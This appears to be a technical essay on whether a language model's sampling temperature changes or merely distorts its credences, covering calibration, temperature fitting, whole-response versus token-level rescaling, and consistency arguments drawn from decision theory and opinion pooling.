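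Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) directly tested half of the prediction in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*. They measured the log loss of base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families on human-written text at temperatures of 1, 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. Lowering the temperature below 1 increased the loss. They didn't try temperatures above 1, so the results don't show whether raising the temperature would reduce the loss.

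The argument depends on how developers train the model. Some image classifiers are badly overconfident, even though they also learn by minimising log loss. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, attribute this to when training stops. People who train language models stop before the loss on held-out text rises, but people who train classifiers care about the number of errors, so they often continue after the held-out loss starts to rise.

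### From tokens to answers

The case for T = 1 so far concerns single tokens, but a credence in an answer covers every wording of it, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Training never scores the total probability of these wordings. Nakkiran and colleagues ask whether base models are still calibrated about answers.

They sort a model's possible responses into answer classes and add up the probabilities in each class. The class with the largest total is the model's favoured answer, and that total is its confidence. They then consider a family of adjustments that raise or lower the probability of every response giving the favoured answer, by an amount that depends only on the confidence. If $c_x$ is the confidence for question x, and τ is any function that turns a confidence into a number between −1 and 1, the adjusted probability of a response z is

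$$\tilde p(z\mid x)\;\propto\;\begin{cases} e^{\tau(c_x)}\,p(z\mid x) & \text{if } z \text{ gives the favoured answer}\\ p(z\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Their main theorem is that a model is perfectly calibrated about its favoured answers if and only if none of these adjustments would lower its log loss. For example, if a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, moving 10 percentage points of probability from the favoured answer to the alternatives on those questions would lower its log loss by about 0.02 per question. When "Yes" and "No" are the only possible responses, a small change of temperature is one of these adjustments, so it could not lower a calibrated model's loss. With longer responses, changing the temperature also moves probability between different wordings of the same answer, which the theorem doesn't cover.

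The rest of Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation is partly conjecture. They assume that a base model has already made every adjustment that is easy for it to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely overall, it must start by changing the probabilities of its first token. Doing this correctly requires estimating how likely each opening is to end in "Paris". They prove that a model with such estimates at every point in its response could make the adjustments with only a small addition to the network. They conclude that a base model should be calibrated when it can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed.

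To test this, they ran over 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama models. The questions came from two sets of maths problems, one at grade-school level and one mostly at competition level, and two sets of factual questions. Each prompt began with five worked examples, which steered the model towards answering in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or (for the maths problems) after writing out its reasoning. They drew 50 responses to each question at T = 1. For full sentences and factual answers, they used another language model to identify the answers and group those with the same meaning. They took the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence.

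Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly every test. It made little difference whether they answered in a word or a sentence, and models with under a billion parameters were calibrated about as well as much larger ones. More accurate models weren't better calibrated. This fits the theory, because a weak model can have a low loss for its size and still be unsure of most answers.

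Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues looked more closely at three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and one trained with SFT followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO). In SFT, a model continues to minimise log loss, but on example conversations. DPO uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two. This suggests that the change of objective, rather than further training itself, worsens calibration, though the comparison covers only one family of models.

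Even base models were underconfident on the maths problems when they wrote out their reasoning. On the grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it was often only modestly more common than the wrong answers. The same kinds of model were calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately. The theory predicts some miscalibration here, because a model that needs to work through a problem can't predict its answer before it starts, but it doesn't predict underconfidence in particular. A plausible reason for the underconfidence is that sampling introduces occasional errors into a long calculation, and each error produces a different wrong answer.

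Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They added a small trainable component to five Qwen2.5 base models and trained it to produce each model's eventual answers to the grade-school problems directly from the question, whether or not those answers were correct. The original model tended to be well calibrated where the component could closely match the distribution of its answers, and less well calibrated where it couldn't, which was mostly in the cases with written reasoning.

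These results partly supply the positive reason that Keeling and Street found missing. When a base model answers directly at T = 1, the frequency of its most common answer is a good guide to how likely that answer is to be right, and there is a plausible account of how training produces this match. However, the account requires only that the model carry information about its own future answers, whereas a credence about Paris would have to be about the city itself.

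When a base model works through a maths problem at T = 1, its training temperature, its samples come from exactly the probabilities that training shaped. Yet in the reasoning results, its answer frequencies understate how often it is right, and a lower temperature would probably bring them closer. T = 1 therefore shows "the model's own probabilities" if the phrase means its probabilities of writing each answer, but another temperature may do better if it means how confident the model should be.

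### What the training temperature doesn't cover

A proper scoring rule connects a forecaster's report to the forecaster's credence because the forecaster has a credence and chooses what to report. Training a network involves no such choice. It changes the weights until the output probabilities predict text well, whether or not the network has any credences. The argument for T = 1 therefore assumes that the network contains an estimate of what comes next. If it does, the output at T = 1 is the best place to read that estimate, because outputting a rescaled version would raise the training loss, and training could easily remove the rescaling.

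Even then, the estimate is about what text is likely to say, which can differ from what is true. Keeling and Street point out that if researchers attributed to models only credences about which token follows which, those attributions could be shorthand for output probabilities. But researchers also attribute credences about film directors and capital cities. If 60% of the texts answering a question repeat a popular misconception and 40% give the truth, a model minimizes log loss by putting 0.60 on the misconception, even if the network elsewhere represents it as false. Kalai and colleagues note that base models copy errors from their training text. Nakkiran and colleagues say their theory gives no reason to expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The questions they tested mostly have answers that written sources get right, which may be why predicting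 text and tracking the truth gave the same results.

Most people use post-trained models, and the argument doesn't apply to those if the later training used another objective. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and noticeably less so afterwards. As with the biased coin, a model rewarded for right answers does best by always giving its most probable answer. If "Yes" has an 80% chance of being right and the model gives it that probability, it earns an average of 0.68 points at T = 1 and 0.76 at T = 0.5, with one point for each right answer. Rescaling accurate probabilities can't improve log loss, but sharpening them increases this reward. After enough such training, the probabilities at T = 1 would show a policy for earning points.

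Right-or-wrong grading is common. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing, however unsure it is. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold, and deducting enough points for mistakes that following this instruction gives the best score. This would reward a model for recognising when it is unsure. It still wouldn't be a reason to sample at T = 1, because a model that is 80% sure of an answer and faces a 50% threshold scores highest on average by giving that answer every time.

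Post-training can also correct some of the misconceptions that base models copy, so a post-trained model may be better informed about the world than its base model even though its probabilities are a worse guide to its confidence. Developers can fit a new temperature to make the probabilities match accuracy more closely, but the justification for using that temperature differs from the justification for using the training temperature.

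Long texts cause a problem even for base models. During training, a network predicts each next token from human writing, but when it generates text, it predicts from its own earlier output. Cao and colleagues gave base models with up to 72 billion parameters the openings of Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs, and let them continue at T = 1 for up to 1,024 tokens. They compared the models' expected loss per token on their own continuations with their actual loss on human ones. The expected loss increased as the continuations grew longer, while the loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly. Larger models did little better on ordinary prose. The results suggest that reducing the gap tenfold would take about ten billion times as much data. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already found the same drift in GPT-2.

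Mattei and Loureiro's condition therefore fails at T = 1 for complete responses, although training does single out T = 1 for the next token. The model's loss on human text is lower than its expected loss on its own text, so a whole-response temperature somewhat below 1 would predict human writing better. Training doesn't make this adjustment because it is hard to learn. The network would have to predict, for each possible next token, how uncertain everything after it would be. Lowering the temperature token by token is an imperfect substitute. Cao and colleagues found that it reduced the drift but made the models worse at predicting human text, and that instruction tuning had the same two effects.

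### A sampler that misreports at every temperature

For ordinary language models, which write from left to right, drawing each token at T = 1 with no truncation samples exactly from the model's distribution. This isn't guaranteed for diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text over several rounds. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) studied two of these models, LLaDA and Dream.

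In each round, the sampler chooses which positions to fill and which tokens to put there. LLaDA's default rule draws a token for every empty position, keeps the draws with the highest probabilities, and discards the rest, so an unlikely token can be drawn but not kept. In one round that Che and colleagues examined, the sampler drew "She", the less likely pronoun, for one position, and the default rule ranked that position 25th of 28 for keeping. An alternative rule, which ranks each position by the probability of its most likely token regardless of which token was drawn, ranked the same position 3rd.

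To find out how the default rule affects the model's probabilities, the researchers had to measure those probabilities separately. They asked the model for short stories about people in 60 occupations and measured the probability that the main character would be a woman, using a single pass through the network before it had written anything. They call this probability the model's "belief", though it is about a pronoun in a story. To check the measurement, they also generated stories with a slow procedure that should sample exactly from a consistent model. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.97 for LLaDA.

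For stories about a manager, LLaDA put 66% on a woman, but its default sampler wrote about a woman only 21% of the time. Across all the occupations, Che and colleagues measured how steeply the log-odds of a woman in the finished stories rose with the log-odds in the model. A slope of 1 means that the sampler passes on differences between occupations faithfully, and a higher slope means that it exaggerates them. They repeated this for LLaDA at five temperatures:

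| Temperature | Slope with the default rule | Slope with the alternative rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.00 | 1.81 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 1.44 |
| 0.7 | 1.78 | 1.16 |
| 1.0 | 1.73 | 0.76 |
| 1.3 | 1.43 | 0.57 |

With the default rule, no temperature in this range brings the slope down to 1. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens come up more often, but the rule still discards them. With the alternative rule, the slope passes through 1 between T = 0.7 and T = 1. Its value of 0.76 at T = 1 comes from filling two positions per round. With one position per round, the slope was 1.01, as the theory of exact sampling predicts, but the text was often garbled.

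Che and colleagues supported this diagnosis with an artificial model whose correct probabilities they could calculate. They sampled from it at T = 1, one position at a time. The default rule gave a slope of 3.34 and the alternative gave 0.98, so the exaggeration can't be due to an error in reading the model's probabilities.

The case supports part of Keeling and Street's argument, since a model can have definite probabilities that its answer frequencies don't match at any available temperature. It also shows that the mismatch can be fixed without changing the temperature. Che and colleagues wrote a sampler that first chooses the main character's pronoun, using the model's unscaled probabilities, and then fills in the rest of the story as usual. With this sampler, LLaDA's slope stayed between 1.02 and 1.04 at all five temperatures. Someone who equates a model's beliefs with the probabilities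 of its finished output would have to say that choosing the pronoun first changed what LLaDA believed about managers.

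## If the rescaled probabilities were beliefs, would they be consistent?

It follows from the arithmetic alone that a model whose answers to related questions agree at T = 1 can contradict itself at another temperature. If changing the temperature gave the model new credences, they should be at least as consistent as the old ones.

### One answer, several wordings

When a model chooses a single token, rescaling preserves the order of the tokens' probabilities, which still sum to 1. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only adjustment linear in the logits that never changes which option is most probable. That guarantee covers individual tokens, but an answer is usually a group of tokens. Rescaling changes the ratios between the tokens' probabilities, so it also changes a group's share of the total.

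Suppose a model answers "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" with "No" at 0.40, "Yes" at 0.35 and "Yeah" at 0.25. Under the additive bridge principle, which adds the probabilities of tokens that mean the same thing, its credence that Fincher directed the film is 0.60. At T = 0.5 the three probabilities are squared, giving 0.16, 0.1225 and 0.0625, so "Yes" and "Yeah" together make up 0.54 of the total. At T = 0.25 they make up 0.42. As the temperature falls below about 0.38, the model switches from favouring yes to favouring no, although "No" is the most likely single token throughout.

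The size of the effect depends on how many wordings an answer has. In this table, "No" has 0.40 at T = 1, and the other 0.60 is split evenly between one, two or three ways of saying yes:

| Ways of saying yes | Total for yes at T = 2 | At T = 1 | At T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

The rows differ only in vocabulary, which has no bearing on who directed the film.

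An obvious fix is to add up the probabilities of wordings with the same meaning before applying the temperature, which gives 0.69 at T = 0.5 in every row. Ordinary samplers don't do this, because they would have to sort the possible replies by meaning before drawing a token. A deeper problem also remains, because propositions can themselves be grouped into broader ones.

Suppose that at T = 1 a model is asked in which city an actor was born, and it gives Denver 0.40, Dallas 0.35 and Houston 0.25. Asked for the state, it gives Texas 0.60 and Colorado 0.40, which is consistent with its city answers. At T = 0.5, the probability of Texas is 0.536 if we add up the Texas cities, but 0.692 if the model is asked for the state. If the model used these numbers as prices, a bettor could make a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees the model a loss. The bettor would buy bets on Dallas and Houston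 that each pay one dollar, for 53.6 cents in total, and sell the model a one-dollar bet on Texas for 69.2 cents. The bettor would then keep 15.6 cents wherever the actor was born.

### Token by token or all at once

When an answer is several tokens long, it also matters whether temperature is applied to each token in turn or to the response as a whole. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) calls the first kind of rescaling "myopic" and the second "long horizon".

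Suppose a response opens with token A with probability 0.6 or token B with probability 0.4. A has ten equally likely continuations, so each complete response that starts with A has a probability of 0.06. B has only one continuation, so that response has a probability of 0.4. At T = 0.5, token-by-token rescaling squares 0.6 and 0.4 and normalises the results, which makes A the more likely opening, at 0.69. Whole-response rescaling instead squares the probabilities of the eleven complete responses. The ten A responses then have a combined weight of 10 × 0.0036, or 0.036, against 0.16 for B, which makes B the more likely opening, at 0.82.

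In general, if x ranges over the complete responses that start with a given token, the weight of that token is

$$\Big(\sum_x p(x)\Big)^{1/T}\ \text{(token by token)} \qquad \sum_x p(x)^{1/T}\ \text{(whole response)}$$

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call these an exponent of sums and a sum of exponents. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) traces the difference to the totals that the sampler divides by at each step to make the probabilities add up to 1. The two methods agree only if the product of those totals is the same for every response. In the example, the first-step total is 0.52 for both openings, but the second-step total is 0.1 after A and 1 after B. Dividing by 0.1 makes each A response ten times more probable, relative to B, than it would be under whole-response rescaling.

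Neither method gives numbers that look much like credences. Whole-response rescaling lowers the probability of an answer that has many wordings. If all ten continuations of A mean the same thing, the probability of that answer drops from 0.60 to 0.18.

Token-by-token rescaling makes the result depend on which answers start with the same token. Shih and colleagues imagine a model choosing between "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door", all equally likely. Lowering the temperature favours the two actions that start with "tap". Similarly, suppose a model gives David Fincher 0.3, David Lynch 0.3 and Quentin Tarantino 0.4. At T = 0.5, "David" gets 0.69, split equally between Fincher and Lynch. Each now has 0.35, more than Tarantino's 0.31, because they share a first name.

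### Learning and grouping

Economists have studied a similar question about people whose beliefs distort the true probabilities. In *Coherent Distorted Beliefs*, Chambers, Masatlioglu and Raymond (2023) ask which distortions commute with conditioning, meaning that a person ends up with the same probabilities whether they distort them before or after ruling out some possibilities.

Whole-response rescaling passes this test. Suppose we learn that the actor wasn't born in Denver. If we condition first, Dallas gets 0.58 and Houston 0.42, and rescaling at T = 0.5 then raises Dallas to 0.66. If we rescale first, Dallas gets 0.355 and Houston 0.181, and ruling out Denver then raises Dallas to 0.66. The two orders always give the same result, because ruling something out divides all the remaining probabilities by the same number, which cancels when we rescale.

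Chambers and colleagues also prove a converse for three or more possibilities. Any continuous distortion that commutes with conditioning, and keeps zero probabilities zero and positive ones positive, must raise every probability to the same power. It may also multiply each probability by a fixed weight. Temperature is the case with equal weights and a power of 1/T, so rescaling the probabilities of whole responses is close to the only rule that meets these conditions.

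But they then add a requirement about grouping. The new probability of Texas, for example, should depend only on its old probability, not on how that was divided between Dallas and Houston. Only a power of 1 satisfies both requirements, so every temperature other than 1 fails at least one.

Token-by-token rescaling fails differently. It is consistent with one kind of grouping, by opening token, since A's rescaled probability of 0.69 depends only on its original probability of 0.6. As a result, the probabilities can depend on whether we condition before or after rescaling. Suppose we learn that the response is either B's or one particular A response. Conditioning first and then rescaling at T = 0.5 gives the A response a probability of 0.02, while rescaling first gives it 0.18.

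Even whole-response rescaling is consistent only when the evidence rules possibilities out completely, and most evidence just makes some of them less likely. Suppose the odds on Yes are four to one and a witness's evidence favours No by two to one. Updating first brings the odds down to two to one, and halving the temperature then makes them four to one. Halving the temperature first makes the odds sixteen to one, and the evidence then brings them down to eight to one. The two results would agree if a believer at T = 0.5 also overreacted to evidence, treating two to one as four to one. Chambers and colleagues show that the power applied to the evidence does have to match the power applied to the odds in this way. But the believer's probabilities for the different things the witness might say would then not add up to 1, and requiring that they do forces the power back to 1.

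A similar trade-off appears in the theory of opinion pooling, which studies how to merge several people's credences into one set. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) explains that averaging respects grouping, because the merged credence in Texas depends only on each person's credence in Texas. But averaging doesn't commute with learning unless one person gets all the weight. Geometric pooling, which multiplies people's probabilities after raising each to a power set by that person's weight, does commute with learning but doesn't respect grouping. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) describes all the rules that commute with learning and gives conditions under which they must be geometric.

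Setting T = 2 gives the same result as geometrically pooling the model's probabilities, at equal weight, with those of someone who considers every option equally likely. Setting T = 0.5 squares the model's probabilities, as though a second witness with independent evidence had reported the same opinion. This can be sensible when there is a second witness. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a doctor who is 97% sure of a dosage and finds that an equally qualified colleague is 96% sure, which arguably should make the first doctor more confident. But setting T = 0.5 counts the model's own opinion twice, without a second opinion to justify the added confidence.

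### The smallest change for a given amount of uncertainty

Mattei and Loureiro present a result that makes rescaling look more principled. Suppose we want the distribution that has a particular entropy, or spread, and is otherwise as close as possible to the model's own by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the model has a single most probable option and gives every option a nonzero probability, the solution is always the model's distribution at some temperature.

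Changing one's credences as little as possible is an attractive policy when new evidence requires a change. But a user who sets T = 0.5 gives the model no evidence that it should be more certain, and so no reason to adopt credences with that entropy. Without such a reason, the result shows only that temperature reaches that entropy with as little change as possible, which doesn't support the view that temperature edits belief.

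The result also applies to a single choice, or to complete responses rescaled all at once. Mattei and Loureiro show that when rescaling is done token by token, a higher temperature can make the complete responses less spread out. In their example, a model writes two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1, the second token is nearly a coin flip, and after a 0 it is almost certain. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the first token more even, but it also makes the model less likely to start with 1, the case where the second token is uncertain, so the total entropy falls from 1.077 to 1.053.

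That drop is tiny, but the effect can be larger. In the example with openings A and B, lowering the temperature from T = 1 to T = 0.5 token by token raises the entropy of the complete responses from 2.05 to 2.21, because the model samples the opening with ten continuations more often. Rescaling whole responses instead lowers the entropy to 0.90. If a lower temperature made a model more confident, we wouldn't expect it to make the model less certain about its response.

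### Rescaling whole responses in practice

Rescaling the probabilities of whole responses exactly is impractical, but researchers have found ways to approximate it. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned models on reweighted text and reported that this improved GPT-2's accuracy on analogy questions by 10% compared with token-by-token rescaling. Karan and Du's method, power sampling, requires no training. It generates a response in blocks, repeatedly picking a random earlier point and rewriting everything after it. Whether it keeps each rewrite depends partly on the probabilities the model assigns to the old and new versions. Given enough rewrites, its responses would follow the rescaled whole-response distribution.

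Karan and Du aimed for T = 0.25. On 500 competition maths problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 49.6% right at T = 1, 69.0% with token-by-token rescaling and 74.8% with power sampling. Reinforcement learning on similar problems raised its score to 78.5%. Karan and Du conclude that base models can reason better than ordinary sampling shows. One could go further and suggest that whole-response rescaling reveals what a model really believes.

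Later work makes that hard to maintain. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that existing samplers don't get close to the whole-response distribution with realistic amounts of computing. They compared one of these samplers with a cruder method that writes 16 responses in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps copies of the four most probable so far. Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.6% with the sampler and 70.0% with the cruder method on the same maths problems, so most of the gain seems to come from picking probable responses.

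Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the whole-response distribution at T = 0.25 much more closely. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.4%, up from 75.4% with token-by-token rescaling, but Phi-3.5-mini did worse than it had with the inaccurate sampler. The base version of Qwen collapsed into very short answers. Adding a token can't raise the probability of a response, so whole-response rescaling favours short answers, whether or not they are true.

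Something similar to the flip from yes to no also happens in real models. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) drew eight responses to each problem at T = 1 and took a vote over their answers. They then repeated the vote, weighting each response as whole-response rescaling at T = 0.25 would. The weighted vote did worse in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. In the worst case, the score on a set of olympiad-level maths problems fell from 34.1% to 15.7%.

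Yang and colleagues explain that several moderately likely solutions can lead to the right answer while the single most likely solution leads to a wrong one. The right answer then has the higher total probability, but raising each solution's probability to a power before adding gives the wrong answer the higher total. In one setting, the probability of a correct answer typically rose from 0.43 to 0.46, but its lead over the strongest wrong answer fell from 0.13 to −0.07. These figures are a rough guide to what exact rescaling would do, because with only eight responses, the single most probable one may often have decided the weighted vote.

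### Models that are inconsistent anyway

Someone who thinks temperature changes belief can fairly reply that real models' probabilities are already inconsistent at T = 1, so there is no consistency to lose. An inconsistent model could even become more consistent at another temperature. Suppose that at T = 1 the probabilities of the Texas cities add up to 0.60, as before, but the probability of Texas when the model is asked for the state is only 0.55. At T = 0.7, both figures are 0.57.

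That temperature fixes one pair of questions, though, and another pair would generally need a different one. Consistency can also improve for reasons unrelated to what the statements say. At a very high temperature, a model choosing only between "yes" and "no" gives each a probability of 0.5, so its credences in any statement and its negation add up to 1. But if exactly one of three labels applies to a text, its credences in the three labels add up to 1.5 instead of 1. A useful test would therefore measure consistency on several kinds of question at once. It would take little compute for one-token answers, because researchers can record the probabilities once and rescale them to any temperature afterwards.

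The reply also treats two sources of inconsistency as one. Inconsistency at T = 1 comes from the model or from how we question it, and better training or better questions might reduce it. Rescaling introduces inconsistency even in a model that has none. If temperature changed beliefs, a perfectly consistent model would become inconsistent on every subject it was unsure about as soon as a user moved the setting away from 1, and would become consistent again when the user moved it back. That is possible, but it is simpler to suppose that the credences stay the same and the sampler distorts them in the output.

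## When a temperature is fitted so that confidence matches accuracy, whose confidence is it?

A user who sets T = 0.5 gives the model no reason to be more certain. Researchers who calibrate a model choose the temperature by checking the model's answers against the truth, so they have a reason for their choice. If any change of temperature moves a model's probabilities towards what it believes, or ought to believe, calibration should.

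### Fitting the temperature

In temperature calibration, researchers start with questions that have known answers and were not used in training. They record the logits the model gives to the possible answers, then search for the temperature that minimizes the average log loss on the correct answers. They then divide the model's logits by that temperature on every new question, without changing the weights.

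Suppose a model gives probability 0.9 to its favoured answer on each of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and 750 of those answers are right. At temperature T, its confidence q and its average loss L are

$$q(T) = \frac{9^{1/T}}{9^{1/T}+1} \qquad L(T) = -0.75\ln q(T) - 0.25\ln\big(1-q(T)\big)$$

| Temperature | Confidence | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.655 |
| 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.574 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.562 |
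| 3 | 0.68 | 0.576 |

The loss is lowest at T = 2, which turns odds of nine to one into three to one. The model's confidence is now 0.75, the same as its accuracy.

To measure the improvement, researchers usually sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. The result is the expected calibration error. If bin m holds $n_m$ of the n answers, it is

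$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

In the example, every answer falls in one bin, and the error drops from 0.15 to 0.

Mattei and Loureiro describe an alternative to minimising log loss, which is to pick the temperature at which average confidence equals accuracy. Both methods give T = 2 in the example, but they can give different temperatures when confidence varies. Suppose a model gives 0.99 to 500 answers, of which 90% are right, and 0.60 to another 500, of which 60% are right. Minimising log loss gives a temperature of about 2.04, while matching the averages gives about 1.67. Neither makes confidence match accuracy in both groups. At T = 2.04, the 0.99 falls to 0.90, which matches that group's accuracy, but the 0.60 was already accurate and falls to 0.55.

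The fit also depends on luck if there are few labelled answers. A model that is right 75% of the time has about a 6% chance of getting all ten labelled questions right in a set of ten. If it does, the loss keeps falling as T approaches 0, so the fit would make the model certain of everything. One safeguard Mattei and Loureiro suggest is to rule out temperatures below 1.

### From a test to a correction

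In 1958, Cox used a version of this adjustment to test forecasts, not to repair them. His null hypothesis was that the best temperature is 1. Medical researchers still use versions of the test, according to Mattei and Loureiro.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues made the adjustment a standard correction for neural networks with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). In one experiment, they trained a 110-layer network to sort small photographs into 100 categories, using 45,000 images for training, 5,000 to fit the temperature and 10,000 for testing. The correction reduced the network's calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26% without changing any of its classifications. It reduced the error in 18 of 19 combinations of network and dataset, and in the remaining one the error was already below 1%.

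More flexible corrections did no better on these photographs, so almost everything wrong with this network's confidence was a matter of scale. When Guo and colleagues gave each category its own scaling factor, the factors were nearly equal and the error was 1.32%. A correction with about 10,000 adjustable numbers overfitted the 5,000 images and raised the error to 25.49%.

The network probably needed correcting because, like other image classifiers, it was trained past the point where its loss on new images began to rise. Guo and colleagues saw this happen in a closely related network, whose error rate fell from 29% to 27% late in training while its probabilities got worse. Base language models mostly avoid this problem when predicting single tokens, so T = 1 suits them, but many post-trained models need a correction.

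### Tokens or meanings

In a language model's answer, a few tokens state a fact and many only hold the sentence together. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, argue that a single temperature therefore tends to leave the fact-stating tokens overconfident. They added a small network that takes the model's last hidden state, from which the model computes its logits, and outputs a separate temperature for each token. They trained the network on general instructions and responses, with a loss that favoured confidence where the model's top token matched the reference response and an even spread of probability over the whole vocabulary where it didn't.

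On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Llama-2-7b-Chat had a calibration error of 0.298. A single fitted temperature reduced this only to 0.270, while the adaptive temperatures reduced it to 0.125. On TruthfulQA, the questions about common misconceptions, the three figures were 0.507, 0.492 and 0.197. Accuracy didn't change on either test.

Much of the gain came from the special training loss, which pushes confidence down wherever the model errs. When Xie and colleagues trained the adaptive version with ordinary log loss, as they had the single temperature, its error on MMLU was 0.226. It is fairer to compare that figure with the single temperature's 0.270. The difference still suggests that the hidden state contains some information about likely mistakes that the output probabilities leave out, though less than the headline figures suggest.

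Two years later, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, found that one temperature worked better than many. They measured confidence in meanings rather than tokens. For each question they drew ten responses, grouped those that meant the same thing, and calculated confidence in several ways. The simplest measure was the share of responses in the largest group. They fitted each temperature on about 60,000 labelled questions and tested it on 2,000 others.

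On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a calibration error of 0.356 at a fixed temperature of 1 and 0.158 at 0.5. These two temperature labels may be swapped, since lowering the temperature should increase an overconfident model's calibration error. The fitted temperature of 2.00 gave an error of 0.057, compared with 0.149 for adaptive temperatures. Lamb and colleagues think the adaptive method overfits to filler words, the same words that Xie and colleagues thought would spoil the fit of a single temperature.

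Fitting the temperature no longer helped on SQuAD, where each question comes with a passage containing the answer. Llama answered about 95% of the questions correctly and was already well calibrated, with calibration errors of 0.047 and 0.042 at the fixed temperatures and 0.049 at the fitted one. Fitting raised the error of Mistral's Ministral-8B to 0.104, compared with 0.060 and 0.081 at the fixed temperatures.

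Another approach is to group the wordings by meaning, then correct the totals. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives the example of a model assessing a patient. The model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, so the urgent meaning has a total of 0.60. A correction learned from other cases might then lower this to 0.51 and give the other two possibilities 0.48 and 0.01. No single temperature could do this, because a temperature high enough to bring the two leading possibilities almost level would bring the third almost level with them.

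Dixon also differs in fitting the correction to the probabilities that a separately specified statistical model assigns on the same evidence, instead of to a record of right and wrong answers. In experiments with two language models, on simulations and on text about financial markets, the corrected probabilities did better than the confidence figures the models wrote out. They changed little when the prompt was paraphrased, but the order of the evidence still affected them.

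### What one temperature can't do

If a model gives David Lynch a higher probability than David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club*, and each name is a single option, no temperature will reverse that order. In the example with 1,000 questions, 750 answers are right both before and after the correction. The correction also doesn't help find the 250 wrong answers, since every answer now has a confidence of 0.75.

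With more than two options per question, a new temperature can change which questions the model is most confident about. Suppose that at T = 1 the top answer to one question has probability 0.65, with seven others at 0.05 each, and the top answer to another has 0.60, with one other at 0.40. At T = 2, the first top answer falls to 0.34 and the second to 0.55, so their order reverses. Whether the new order is better depends on the questions. On Natural Questions, Lamb and colleagues measured how often a right answer from Llama gets higher confidence than a wrong one. Compared with using a fixed temperature, fitting the temperature raised this rate from 0.741 to 0.810 on one measure of confidence and lowered it from 0.739 to 0.709 on another.

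A fitted temperature may not work on other questions, either. Guo and colleagues assumed that the labelled examples and the later ones come from the same source. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested what happens when they don't. They took four models that had been through preference training, and fitted one temperature to each on general instructions and another on multiple-choice questions like those in the test. The table gives the calibration errors on the test, along with those for CALM, a method of their own that changes the weights:

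| Model | Uncorrected | T fitted on general instructions | T fitted on similar questions | CALM, trained on general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 | 0.088 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 | 0.082 |

For Llama and Vicuna, the temperature fitted on general instructions was worse than no correction. The temperature fitted on similar questions gave the lowest error for all four models.

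CALM is a bilevel method, which solves one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem is to train the model's weights to minimise log loss, given a scaling factor and a shift for each token in the vocabulary. The outer problem is to choose those factors and shifts so that the model's predictions on held-out questions are as spread out as possible. The outer problem uses no labels, so it does not target the point where confidence equals accuracy. Jin and colleagues reason that an overconfident model may pass through that point as its predictions spread out, and they chose the training settings that gave the lowest calibration error while keeping accuracy reasonable. Unlike a temperature, the method can change the model's answers, and Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%.

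The fitted temperature depends on the questions used to fit it. In the work by Lamb and colleagues, the fitted temperature for Llama was 1.26 on a set of trivia questions and 2.00 on Natural Questions. If Llama gives a probability of 0.90 to one of two possible one-token answers, the first temperature lowers this to 0.85 and the second to 0.75. On Natural Questions, another way of measuring confidence gave a temperature of 1.47, which would lower it to 0.82. "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" could appear in either set, so the corrected confidence in its answer depends partly on which set was used to fit the temperature.

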